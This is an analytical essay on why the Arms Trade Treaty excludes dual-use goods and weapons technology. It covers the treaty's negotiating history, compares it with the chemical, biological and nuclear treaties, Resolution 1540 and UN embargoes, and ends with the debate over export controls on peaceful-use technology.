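A camera drone is outside the treaty even if Russian soldiers later hang a grenade under it. Alley notes that the treaty also leaves out unarmed drones with military equipment, even though a buyer could turn them into weapons. Adding the grenade might bring the camera drone within the definition of a combat aircraft, but only after it has crossed the border.

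In October 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies that it accused of helping to make complete Garpiya drones in China for Russia. If the accusation is correct, China had a duty to assess those exports, because the Garpiya, like the Shahed-136, is a long-range, one-way attack drone and counts as a missile. China has no comparable duty over the machine tools that let Russia make thousands of such drones itself.

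### The fifth sale

The treaty does not require the drone company's government to assess the sale of motors and chips. They are not arms under Article 2, and shipping them does not give the ministry the capability to assemble a drone, since it would still need airframes, batteries, radios and a way to release a bomb. They also fall outside the wider reading of Article 4, because nobody designed them specially for military use. The treaty therefore clearly covers only two of the company's five sales, the finished drone and the kit.

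Article 4 would still cover a complete set of civilian parts, because coverage depends on the form of the export and not on whether each part also has a civilian use. If the company packs ordinary motors, chips, frames and release hooks together so that the ministry can build armed drones from them, it is selling such a set.

Article 6 does not apply to the motors and chips alone, because they are outside the treaty's item scope. This is true even if the ministry tells the company's government that it will put them into drones and bomb a market. The government might bear responsibility under general international law for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, but that rule does not require it to run a licensing system or assess the sale in advance.

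There are good reasons to leave dual-use goods out of the treaty. EU members authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, and refused only 487 transactions on security grounds, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25 per cent. These figures cover only exports that needed authorisation, so a treaty that covered every ordinary motor and chip would affect far more trade. Many parties are still struggling to write control lists for rifles and their parts. A poor country might also reasonably fear that richer ones would use a dual-use rule to deny it machine tools for its industry.

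Ukraine would also have had reason to worry, because it buys Chinese drone parts for its own defence and was among the five largest destinations for the EU's authorised dual-use exports in 2024. A duty to assess these goods might not have helped Ukraine, since each exporting government would have made its own judgement and China could still have approved the sales to Russia.

The treaty's omission of dual-use goods is hard to defend where a government knows what the goods are for. A party can refuse to sell Russia missiles and still supply the lathes, engines and electronics for a missile factory, and the treaty does not require it to consider what the missiles will hit. A narrow catch-all duty would address this without a long list of civilian goods. It could apply Article 6 to any item that the exporting government knows will go into listed weapons for use against civilians. The duty would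 have little effect on farmers or makers of hospital scanners. Its weakness would be the knowledge requirement, since a government that wants the trade can avoid asking who the customer is.

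## Why the negotiators left technology and dual-use goods out

Few governments asked for the treaty to cover dual-use goods, and the 2011 drafts already excluded them. Technology had much wider support and stayed in the drafts for at least 16 months, until the chair removed it at the start of the negotiating conference in July 2012.

### What governments asked for in 2007

In December 2006 the General Assembly asked all UN members whether a treaty on the arms trade was feasible and what it should cover. Of the 97 states that had replied by late October 2007, 89 called it feasible, according to Disarmament Insight's blog post *The Arms Trade Treaty that States Want* (2007). In *Analysis of States' Views on an Arms Trade Treaty*, written for UNIDIR, Parker (2007) counted how many states had asked for each item and activity to be covered. Kozyulin's study of technology transfers and Parker's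 follow-up, *Implications of States’ Views on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2008), both draw on that count, but their figures differ.

| What states wanted covered | Kozyulin | Parker (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 51 | 51 |
| Dual-use goods | 27 | 22 |
| Intangible transfers | 15 | 17 |
| Licensed production | 8 | 8 |

Neither work explains the difference. Kozyulin's figures are easier to check because he names every state, and the names add up to his totals. A late reply could have raised the number for intangible transfers but not lowered the one for dual-use goods. Parker may have moved Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom out of the dual-use group because they wanted experts to study the question first, but that would account for only three of the five missing states.

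The figures of 51 and 15 differ because 51 states listed technology among the items a treaty should cover, while 15 named intangible transfers among the activities it should regulate. Ten states did both. The other five (Ecuador, Finland, France, Iceland and Senegal) named only the activity, so 56 states asked for at least one of the two. The remaining 41 that listed technology did not say how it would travel. Most technology can be sent by email, and none of the 41 said that emails should be exempt.

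The low figure for licensed production is misleading for a similar reason. Parker thinks many states probably meant to include licensed production when they named technology.

The figure of 51 may also be slightly too high, because it counts states that mentioned manufacturing technology, technology in general or "technological development". Six of the 51 (Australia, Cyprus, Ireland, Japan, Peru and Turkey) mentioned "technological development", which can simply mean that the treaty should keep up with new weapons, not that states should license transfers of technology such as rifle drawings.

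Even so, about as many states named technology (51) as parts and components (49), which the treaty covers in Article 4, and only somewhat more named ammunition (62). These totals therefore don't explain why the treaty covers parts but not technology. The list of states that named technology is a better clue. It includes the large exporters Germany, Italy, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Russia, China or India.

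### The expert group and the drafts of 2011

A group of government experts considered the subject in 2008. According to Kozyulin, the group reported that companies were making more weapons through joint ventures and licences, and that most arms-producing states relied increasingly on technology from abroad. The experts discussed technology for making weapons and ammunition as a possible item for the treaty to cover, and technology transfer and licensed production as possible activities.

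Kozyulin writes in one place that the group thought technology should be included and in another that it was only potentially covered. The second account fits better with the vote in October 2008, when states overwhelmingly backed an open-ended working group to keep studying whether a treaty was feasible, as Anders and Moreau reported in *Towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (2008). States would hardly have voted for more study if the experts had already settled the list of items.

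The Argentine ambassador Roberto García Moritán chaired the preparatory committee that followed. He wrote a series of informal papers based on his impressions of what states wanted. Amnesty International's *Arms for Repression* (2011) reproduces the list of items in his paper of 3 March 2011. The list has 12 categories, from tanks to ammunition and parts, and the last is technology and equipment "specifically and exclusively designed and used" to develop, manufacture or maintain the others.

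The word "exclusively" ruled out dual-use goods. A mould for an armed drone's wing would have met the test, but an ordinary lathe would not. The paper put a similar limit on parts. Observers at the meeting noticed the consequence at once and reported it in *Day 4 of the Second PrepCom* (2011). The test was also stricter than the Munitions List's, which does not depend on whether an item has any other use.

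Governments responded to the March paper during the same meeting. Cuba called the list of items excessively ambitious and said that the treaty should not cover transfers of technology and equipment. Iran wanted the treaty to cover only the weapons in the UN Register, without the missiles. Brazil repeated its opposition to including dual-use goods and had doubts even about including parts. Poland, by contrast, wanted the definition of a transfer to include technology transfer.

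The chair kept technology and equipment in his next paper, dated 14 July 2011, with the same limit. As Kozyulin reports, that paper also defined two activities:

- *Technology transfer* was the export, "by tangible or intangible means", of information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify conventional arms.
- *Manufacture under foreign licence* was an agreement by which someone in the exporting state authorises someone in the importing state to make conventional arms, using technology or arms that the exporting state has supplied.

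Under these definitions, a treaty would have covered at least three of the drone company's five sales, and most of a fourth. The finished drone and the kit were already on the list. The factory licence would have counted as manufacture under foreign licence, and the emailed drawings as technology transfer. The programs that fly and aim the drone would probably have counted as information required to operate it. The treaty would still not have covered the commercial motors and chips.

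The Control Arms coalition (2011) had similarly told the committee that each party should license technology and related equipment under the same system as arms, however the technology was transferred.

Several important governments disliked the July paper as a whole. According to *Day Four of the Third Prepcom* (2011), the United States said it did not bring states closer to agreement, Pakistan was disappointed, India found it unbalanced, and Algeria said it could not be a basis for negotiations. Egypt complained that the terms for the items were unclear and did not follow the Register. In that account, none of the five singled out technology. Brazil did raise it, asking for a new paragraph on the right to development through the acquisition of technology and equipment.

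### How technology disappeared

At the committee's last meeting, in February 2012, some delegations said that the word "technology" could be interpreted in different ways and that controls on technology would be too difficult to implement. Kozyulin does not say which delegations they were.

On 3 July 2012, as the negotiating conference began, the chair circulated a new paper. Acheson (2012), in *Assessement of changes in the Chair's paper*, compared it with the July 2011 version and found that the list of weapons was largely the same but no longer included technology and equipment. The new paper also added a paragraph on preventing circumvention of the treaty. The chair said it did not prejudge the negotiations and was meant to add some "spice" to the discussions.

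The treaty would no longer have listed know-how, but the new paragraph's rule against circumvention might have covered some transfers of it. For example, a government that refused to sell drones to a buyer and then licensed a factory for the same buyer might have broken the rule. This would have been a much weaker control than listing know-how, since few licence deals look like evasion. Acheson does not connect the new paragraph to the removal of know-how.

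Delegates worked on the list of items for the next three weeks. *Documents from the ATT negotiating conference*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes texts on scope from 13 and 23 July. The full draft that the chair issued on 24 July was narrower still. It covered the Register's seven categories plus small arms and light weapons, and no longer mentioned unmanned weapons, as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) complained at the time. Oxfam's *Finishing the job* adds that the article on scope omitted ammunition and parts, so weaker rules applied to them. The conference ended that week without a treaty.

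By the second conference, in March 2013, negotiators were arguing mostly about how far the treaty should cover ammunition and parts. ATT Monitor's *a tale of two treaties* (2013), a commentary on the third draft, objected that many of the draft's rules did not apply to these items and that its definitions of weapons could be fixed at one point in time.

Holtom's SIPRI commentary was an exception, because it still called for a clause against evasion through licensed production and technology transfers. This suggests that the July 2012 paragraph on circumvention had by then been removed or greatly weakened.

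The final text has no general rule against circumvention. Drafts from two years earlier would have regulated technology, but the final preamble mentions technology only to protect legitimate trade in it.

### The arguments against covering technology

The delegations that called technology too hard to define were right that some cases are borderline. UNIDIR's *Towards a Practical and Implementable Arms Trade Treaty* (2011) summarises a seminar held in Geneva in November 2011, where Bruno Gruselle of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French research institute, said that some states might regard an offset as a limited transfer of skill and not as a transfer of technology. Others at the seminar warned that a vague definition would lead to ambiguous duties.

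But the Wassenaar states were already using a workable definition of technology, which Gruselle called solid. Sune Danielsson, the head of the Arrangement's secretariat, told the seminar that its drafters had made it precise to keep members from interpreting it differently. Gruselle suggested leaving out anything in the public domain and setting up a working group of experts for the hard cases. The negotiators also accepted much vaguer terms elsewhere in the treaty, such as "overriding risk". The difficulty of defining technology was a reason to draft carefully, but it does not justify leaving out a complete set of missile drawings, which would count as technology under any definition.

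The argument from development has a long history. Parker writes that the League of Nations tried to regulate the arms trade in 1925 and failed, mainly because smaller states without arms industries thought that licensing and publicity would infringe their sovereignty and make it harder to arm themselves. By 2011 many buyers wanted factories as well as weapons. Kozyulin cites supporters of technology transfer who said that it creates jobs, secures a country's own supply of arms and produces skills that civilian firms can use.

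The economist Jurgen Brauer, whom Kozyulin quotes, argued that countries become able to make weapons as they industrialise, and that nobody can or should stop them from industrialising. He concluded that limits on supply alone would not work and that governments should also try to reduce the demand for arms.

These are good arguments against banning technology transfers, but the proposal was to assess the transfers. Under it, a navy with a clean record could still have bought the plans for a patrol boat. Brauer is right that a country with a car industry will eventually learn to make armoured vehicles, but an exporter can still check who is buying the drawings for one today.

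The reply does not remove the mistrust. Officials in the exporting state would decide what counted as a serious risk, and a country that richer states had refused before would expect them to refuse again. Kozyulin therefore suggests a bargain in which states that gave up military technology might receive civilian technology, finance and help with converting their arms factories, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with nuclear energy. The 2011 drafts included no bargain on that scale, and Brazil's request for a right to development shows there was demand for one.

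Arms makers worried more about paperwork. If every exchange of technical information needed a licence, a manufacturer might have to apply for one before answering a supplier's routine question, and small firms would find this hardest. Thierry Jacobs of the Belgian gun maker FN Herstal showed the seminar how many transactions might be involved, using the example of a company rifle with 150 parts. Some are unregulated commercial parts, some count legally as weapon parts, and a few are critical parts that take real expertise to make.

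Jacobs nevertheless wanted the treaty to include technology. His company feared buyers who would copy its guns, and he thought controls would help stop illegal production. The other manufacturer on the panel, the Nordic ammunition company Nammo, also accepted controls and said the rules should be the same as for exports of controlled products. Both companies are established and benefit when rivals can't copy them, so they don't represent the small subcontractors who might struggle with the paperwork. Their position still makes it hard to claim that the whole industry could not have tolerated controls on technology.

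The chair's paper listed technology both as an item and as an activity, which could have meant several licences for one contract. Participants also suggested reducing the burden by treating technology only as an activity. One licence could then have covered everything in the drone company's factory deal, including thousands of drawings and years of training. But a government that assesses a deal once and then lets it run for five years has less control later on, as do governments that issue bulk licences for F-35 parts.

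Another objection was that a weak common rule might undercut strict national ones. Kozyulin attributes this objection mainly to American experts, and Parker found that some exporting states had the same worry about the treaty as a whole. For example, a company that wants looser rules at home could argue that its government demands more than the treaty requires.

The objection applies equally to tanks, which the treaty covers, and nobody suggested leaving them out to protect American law. A minimum does not require any state to lower its standards. Leaving technology out also gave that company a better argument, since it can now say that the world has agreed on no minimum for technology.

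### Brazil and the dual-use list

The most detailed argument on record against including dual-use goods is Brazil's reply to the 2007 survey, which Parker quotes. Brazil said that covering them could harm their civilian uses, and that negotiating a list and keeping it up to date in a binding treaty might involve "insurmountable difficulties", with little added value. Parker describes dual-use goods as apparently the most controversial category that states proposed.

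Some supporters of a broad treaty had similar doubts about lists. South Korea wanted dual-use goods covered, but warned that it might be almost impossible to agree on a complete, detailed list even of conventional arms. The United Kingdom thought a detailed list would reduce ambiguity but a general one would be easier to keep current.

The Wassenaar states maintain a long dual-use list, but they are a much smaller group, and even there Russia has blocked additions. The treaty's parties would have had to update such a list through formal amendments. Brazil was right on this point, since a list of chips fixed in 2014 would be nearly useless by now.

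Brazil's objection is much weaker against a rule that does not need a list. Parker suggested in 2008 that a definition based on the end use or end user might be more practical than trying to name every item. Amnesty International drafted something close to this in June 2011. Its proposal encouraged states to require permission for unlisted items intended for the use of force by military or police in places under an arms embargo. This catch-all control was modest because it would have been voluntary and applied only where an embargo was already in force.

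The chair's list of March 2011 has no category for dual-use goods. Under his wording, whether such goods were covered depended on what the maker had designed them for, which excluded the worst cases along with the harmless ones. The draft did not cover a lathe bound for a missile factory that supplies a war criminal, just as it did not cover a lathe bound for a tractor plant.

### How far the consensus rule explains the result

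Both negotiating conferences, in July 2012 and March 2013, needed consensus to adopt a treaty, so in principle any one state could block the text, even against fifty-one supporters. The chair also had to reconcile many positions. The Arms Control Association's *How to Reach Consensus on an Arms Trade Treaty* estimated that there were probably more than 100 different views of the treaty, and asked whether negotiators could avoid detail in the text. A rule on technology needs more detail than a rule on tanks, so it was an obvious thing to cut.

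The timing supports this explanation. The chair dropped technology in a paper he wrote himself, before the conference had negotiated the scope. No state had to use its veto for this to happen. The chair only had to expect a veto, or expect that states would accept a shorter list more easily.

Yet the threat of a veto did not remove everything that a powerful state disliked. Amnesty International named the United States as the main opponent of covering ammunition, but the treaty still covers it, in a separate article with fewer duties. The treaty covers parts in the same way. A third article could have required states parties to assess technology exports without having to record or report them, but the published accounts do not show that anyone proposed one in 2012. Technology had fewer defenders who persisted to the end of the negotiations than ammunition and parts did.

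In November 2011 Finland's ambassador in Geneva, Hannu Himanen, told the UNIDIR seminar that a treaty without provisions on technology "would really not be an option". Sixteen months later, a treaty without them was the only one on offer. Finland joined it, as did every other EU member. These governments already controlled technology under their own laws, and may have decided that a treaty covering only weapons was better than no treaty.

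On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. A 2022 article on the treaty reports that a group of 90 states then asked for the text to go to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. No single state could then veto a rule on technology, but the supporters kept the text as it stood because reopening one article would have encouraged other states to reopen the rest. So the treaty that the General Assembly adopted by majority vote was full of compromises made for the sake of unanimity. Those compromises had not won over all the critics, and Cuba, Egypt and India abstained.

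The consensus rule is probably the main reason negotiators dropped technology as early and as quietly as they did, but technology might not have survived under majority voting either. The 51 states that supported including it in 2007 were just over half of those that replied and about a quarter of the UN's members. They were also only answering a survey, and might not have insisted on the point at the end of a difficult conference. Many of the states that did not reply might have accepted a rule on technology, but others might have agreed with Cuba.

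Dual-use goods would most likely have stayed out under any voting rule. On either count, fewer than a third of the states that replied wanted them covered, and several of those had reservations. The chair's wording excluded them more than a year before the first negotiating conference, and there is no sign that anyone seriously tried to bring them back.

It is unclear who, if anyone, persuaded the chair to remove technology. Kozyulin mentions several delegations that opposed covering it but does not name them. Cuba is on record as opposing it outright. Brazil wanted a right to acquire technology, which is not quite the same as opposing an assessment, and in 2007 it was one of the eight states that named licensed production as something to cover. The American, Indian and Egyptian criticisms of the July 2011 paper were broad enough to include technology, but they could equally have been about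 the rest of the paper.

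## Universal agreements that do reach dual-use goods and know-how

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lists chemicals that factories use to make plastics and ink, and its ban extends to toxic chemicals that are on no list. Brazil already belonged to the convention in 2007, when it warned that a binding treaty could hardly contain an up-to-date list of dual-use goods. The Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 also cover dual-use goods, know-how or both. Nearly every state belongs to the three treaties, and the resolution binds every UN member. A universal agreement can therefore cover dual-use goods and know-how, but it is harder to say whether one could do so when the weapons that people make with them are legal.

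### Chemicals defined by their purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and amounts fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The definition also includes munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals.

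Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force puts it in cylinders to drop on a town. Syria joined the convention in 2013. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The attacks were illegal even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, but the ban did not prevent them.

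The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in an annex with three schedules. The schedules determine what companies must declare, which plants inspectors visit most often, and who may buy the chemicals.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Exports to states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Banned since 2000 |
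| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions gave countries that import chemicals a reason to join. By 2025 the convention had 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside, so the restrictions now affect few buyers.

Changing the schedules is much easier than amending the Arms Trade Treaty, whose amendments bind only the parties that accept them. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change to the schedules and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect for every party 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval. If a party objects, the conference of the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

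In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules did not include. The conference added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. However, the poison was already illegal under the purpose test. Slow updates to the list do less harm in this convention than in the Arms Trade Treaty, where the duties do not apply to unlisted items.

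Article I of the convention forbids a party to assist anyone "in any way" to do what the convention prohibits, which covers know-how even though no schedule lists it. Article VII requires each party to outlaw the same conduct by people and companies on its territory. Suppose the foreign ministry in the drone example plans to spray sarin on a rebel town, and the company's government knows this. The government cannot help by supplying finished drones, drawings, instructors or ordinary motors. All five of the company's sales would be assistance with a chemical attack.

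A government that does not know about the plan does not break this rule by allowing the motors to be exported, and the convention does not require it to check orders for motors in advance, as a licensing system would. The convention is stricter about toxic chemicals and their precursors. Article VI requires each party to take the necessary measures to ensure that people on its territory make, use and transfer them only for permitted purposes.

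### Inspecting civilian factories

A state must send declarations to the OPCW within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention entering into force for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). The declarations cover any chemical weapons the state has and its civilian industry. Companies report plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and many plants that make other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons.

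Nearly 5,000 industrial sites are open to routine inspection. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they go more often to sites with more dangerous chemicals. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another party's territory. No party had done so by 2025, even during the dispute over Syria.

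Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are limited, but civilian companies have operated under them since 1997. The main American chemical trade association helped design them and campaigned for the United States to ratify the convention. This example makes arms makers' worries about paperwork easier to answer, though a chemical company has fewer secrets to protect from inspectors than a missile company does.

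### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies a similar purpose test to toxins and to living agents such as bacteria and viruses. Parties may hold them only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as developing a vaccine. The convention does not list specific agents, so it covers new ones created in a laboratory without needing amendment.

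Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to transfer banned agents, toxins and weapons to anyone, or to assist any state or international organisation "in any way" to make or acquire them. Assistance can consist entirely of teaching, so the article covers know-how. The ban on assistance leaves out private groups, an omission that mattered less to governments in 1972, when the convention opened for signature, than it does now.

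No international body checks whether parties comply with the convention. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put business and defence secrets at risk. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three original sponsors, had cheated by secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party.

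Without inspectors, a purpose test depends on what the supplier knows. In 1986 an American culture collection sent anthrax bacteria to the University of Baghdad with the US government's approval. Medical researchers order such samples for ordinary reasons, so the supplier knew what it was shipping and to which address, but not what the bacteria were for. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, used samples from the collection in its weapons programme.

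### Nuclear equipment and the suppliers' lists

The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all its other parties never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III allows a party to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are accounting rules and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

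The treaty does not list the equipment, so exporting states wrote their own lists. One group, the Zangger Committee, published the first in 1974. That year India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and a longer list.

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" has the same weakness as the design test for military chips. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed in a rotor. The finished rotor tube meets the test, but the carbon fibre in its walls may not, because aircraft makers also buy it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much dual-use equipment Iraq had imported for a secret nuclear programme, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a separate list of dual-use goods. The group also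 controls technology, which Article III does not mention.

The NPT covers know-how through its first two articles. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, and Article II bars the other parties from seeking or receiving such help. Neither article expressly bars one state without nuclear weapons from helping another.

The NPT is therefore weaker evidence than the Chemical Weapons Convention that a universal agreement can control dual-use goods by itself. Almost all states accepted the NPT's general duty, but a quarter of them decided what it would cover in a separate forum, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose dual-use list goes beyond what Article III requires.

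### Resolution 1540

In early 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan admitted to passing on nuclear technology. His network had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea through private companies in several countries. That April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose duties on every UN member.

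The resolution requires states to have laws that bar anyone acting without a state's authority from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also set up controls over "related materials", including controls on export, transit and re-export. A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or national control lists that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons or their means of delivery.

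The rule therefore explicitly covers technology, and it binds all UN members, including those that have rejected the Arms Trade Treaty. It also covers some drones, because the resolution counts unmanned systems specially designed to deliver these weapons as means of delivery. If the drone company's engineer wants to email drawings of an aircraft built to spray nerve agent, the company's government must have controls that apply to the email. The resolution does not apply to drawings of an aircraft built to drop ordinary bombs.

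The resolution has no common list and no inspectors. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls but leaves each state to decide what those are, while a Council committee collects reports and matches states with offers of help. A government with few trained officials can pass a suitable law and rarely apply it. Some governments outside the fifteen-member Council objected that such a small body should not write permanent laws for everyone. The drafters avoided the long negotiations a treaty would have required, but lost the commitment that states can develop by taking part in them.

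### Embargoes on licences and training

UN arms embargoes are the closest precedent for the Arms Trade Treaty because they concern conventional weapons, and some of them expressly cover know-how. In 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa through Resolution 418, which required all states to stop supplying arms and spare parts and to stop granting licences to make or maintain them. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted 36 years later, has no rule on licensed production.

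The Council was more lenient about licences that companies had already granted, calling on states only to review them with a view to ending them. By then South African factories were building armoured cars and jet aircraft to French and Italian designs. The embargo raised costs and cut off some advanced equipment, but the country still developed a large arms industry of its own.

Later embargoes also cover training. Resolution 1556 (2004) barred arms supplies to armed groups in Sudan's Darfur region, along with technical training or assistance related to providing, manufacturing, maintaining or using those arms. In 2005 the Council extended the embargo to all the warring parties there, including the government. A company that sent instructors to a drone workshop in Darfur would break this rule even if it never shipped a drone.

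An embargo applies only to the places or groups that the Council names, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. But the embargoes show that states can agree on wording for military know-how. When governments found "technology" too hard to define in 2012, they were already bound to stop technical assistance to several countries.

### How these agreements came to cover so much

Each of the agreements is based on an outcome that its members have prohibited. Once states have agreed that nobody may build a nerve-gas bomb, a one-sentence ban on helping anyone build one covers instructions, training and factory equipment without naming them. Embargoes work the same way, except that the prohibited outcome is a particular buyer getting arms.

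Under a purpose test, the lists only show companies what they must report and customs officers what to look for. The ban doesn't depend on the lists, so negotiators can update them through a quick procedure.

Inspections affect whether states can trust an agreement more than they affect what it covers. The Biological Weapons Convention covers know-how but has no inspectors. By contrast, an exporter of nuclear equipment can rely on more than the buyer's word, because the buyer has opened its plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

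In return, Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article IV of the NPT all promise members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials (or chemicals) and information for peaceful purposes. Diplomats treat the NPT's promise as one of that treaty's three pillars, alongside disarmament and non-proliferation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organized its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference around these pillars, using headings that the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed in 2013.

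### When the weapon itself is legal

The Arms Trade Treaty does not ban any type of weapon, so it has no prohibition on which to base controls on dual-use goods and know-how. No party has promised to give up armed drones, and a rule against assisting "in any way" with making drones would abolish an industry that many parties want to keep.

The purpose test is also harder to apply. An official who learns that a chemical is for a weapon can refuse the export at once. Learning that a guidance chip is for a missile is not enough to decide, because responsible and abusive air forces both want the chip for that purpose. The official has to predict who will fire the missile and at what, perhaps ten years before it is built. Inspectors would not help much, because they could count the drones in a ministry's factory, but the treaty does not limit the number.

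The nuclear case is a partial exception, because most nuclear trade is lawful. The NPT allows a supplier to sell a reactor on conditions, much as Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty allows an exporter to sell drones after assessing the risk. But the reactor's buyer has renounced nuclear weapons, so inspectors know that something is wrong if plutonium goes missing.

These differences are good reasons for the Arms Trade Treaty to have no schedule of machine tools and no inspectors, but they don't rule out a narrow catch-all duty based on Article 6. Such a duty could cover know-how as well as goods and would work much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance.

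### The dispute over peaceful uses

Many developing countries believe the suppliers have not kept their side of these bargains. The developing countries gave up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and accepted inspections, and a group of richer states then refused them equipment under rules they had no say in. They point to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. The Australia Group, a supplier regime formed in 1985, nevertheless requires its members to license exports of many chemicals and of equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, even when the buyer's state is a party in good standing.

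The treatment of India adds to the grievance. India never joined the NPT and has tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. States that had kept their promise not to build a bomb could reasonably question whether keeping it had benefited them.

China has brought the complaint to the UN General Assembly four times. The first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly's 2024 resolution of the same title notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It calls for transparent and inclusive control arrangements and, in wording that closely follows Article XI, urges states not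 to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. It also accepts that states should not abuse the right to peaceful uses to spread weapons.

The UN General Assembly recorded a 2024 vote of 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The resolution gained 27 votes in favour compared with 2021, while the number against was unchanged. The increase came from eight fewer abstentions and 19 more states taking part. Split votes were not unusual that day, as the Assembly adopted 72 disarmament texts with nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

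The sentence about undue restrictions had less support than the resolution as a whole. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on it separately in November 2024 and kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions, according to a United Nations report on the committee's work. Some governments may have wanted more cooperation without accusing the suppliers. Absences could also explain part of the difference, because 20 fewer states voted on the sentence than voted in the Assembly a month later.

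The committee approved a fourth text at the end of October 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as reported by the business news outlet Yicai, it asks states to balance development with security and to strengthen the UN's role. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" and said the text had again passed by a large majority, Xinhua reported.

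The United States, EU members and other Western suppliers have opposed these resolutions. They usually reply that export controls make peaceful trade possible, because companies sell sensitive equipment abroad more readily when officials have checked the buyer. They also argue that the treaties' own meetings already deal with cooperation, and that a parallel debate in the Assembly could weaken the supplier groups.

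The treaty texts allow exporting states to refuse some sales. The NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy applies only in conformity with the duties not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes its list of rights "subject to the provisions of this Convention". A state can therefore refuse to sell a chemical reactor to a plant that is probably making nerve agent without breaching the convention. A policy of refusing whole countries, or of protecting a commercial lead in the name of security, is much harder to reconcile with those articles.

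But the resolutions go further than the treaties. The 2024 resolution recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes, without limiting it to nuclear energy, chemistry or biology. No treaty recognises such a right for computer chips or machine tools, and a General Assembly resolution cannot create one.

China's own conduct weakens its case for open access to peaceful technology. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that non-proliferation should not undermine any country's right to the peaceful use of science and technology. But China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and nine months after that statement it banned dual-use exports to Rheinmetall and other EU entities. This inconsistency doesn't answer the same complaint when it comes from a country without a supplier group to join or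 rare materials to withhold.

The supplier groups keep their members' refusals confidential, so it is hard to establish how often suppliers refuse peaceful buyers. The EU's small number of refusals in 2024 suggests that outright denial is uncommon, but that number leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, and sellers who turned down an order to avoid the paperwork.

A rule on know-how in the Arms Trade Treaty would meet the same distrust, and the treaty could do less to overcome it. A state that wants a reactor can give its supplier a reason to agree by accepting inspections. If a state wants the drawings for a drone, it can promise not to bomb civilians, but the treaty has no inspectors to check that it keeps that promise.

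## AI chips, model weights and knowledge as items to be controlled

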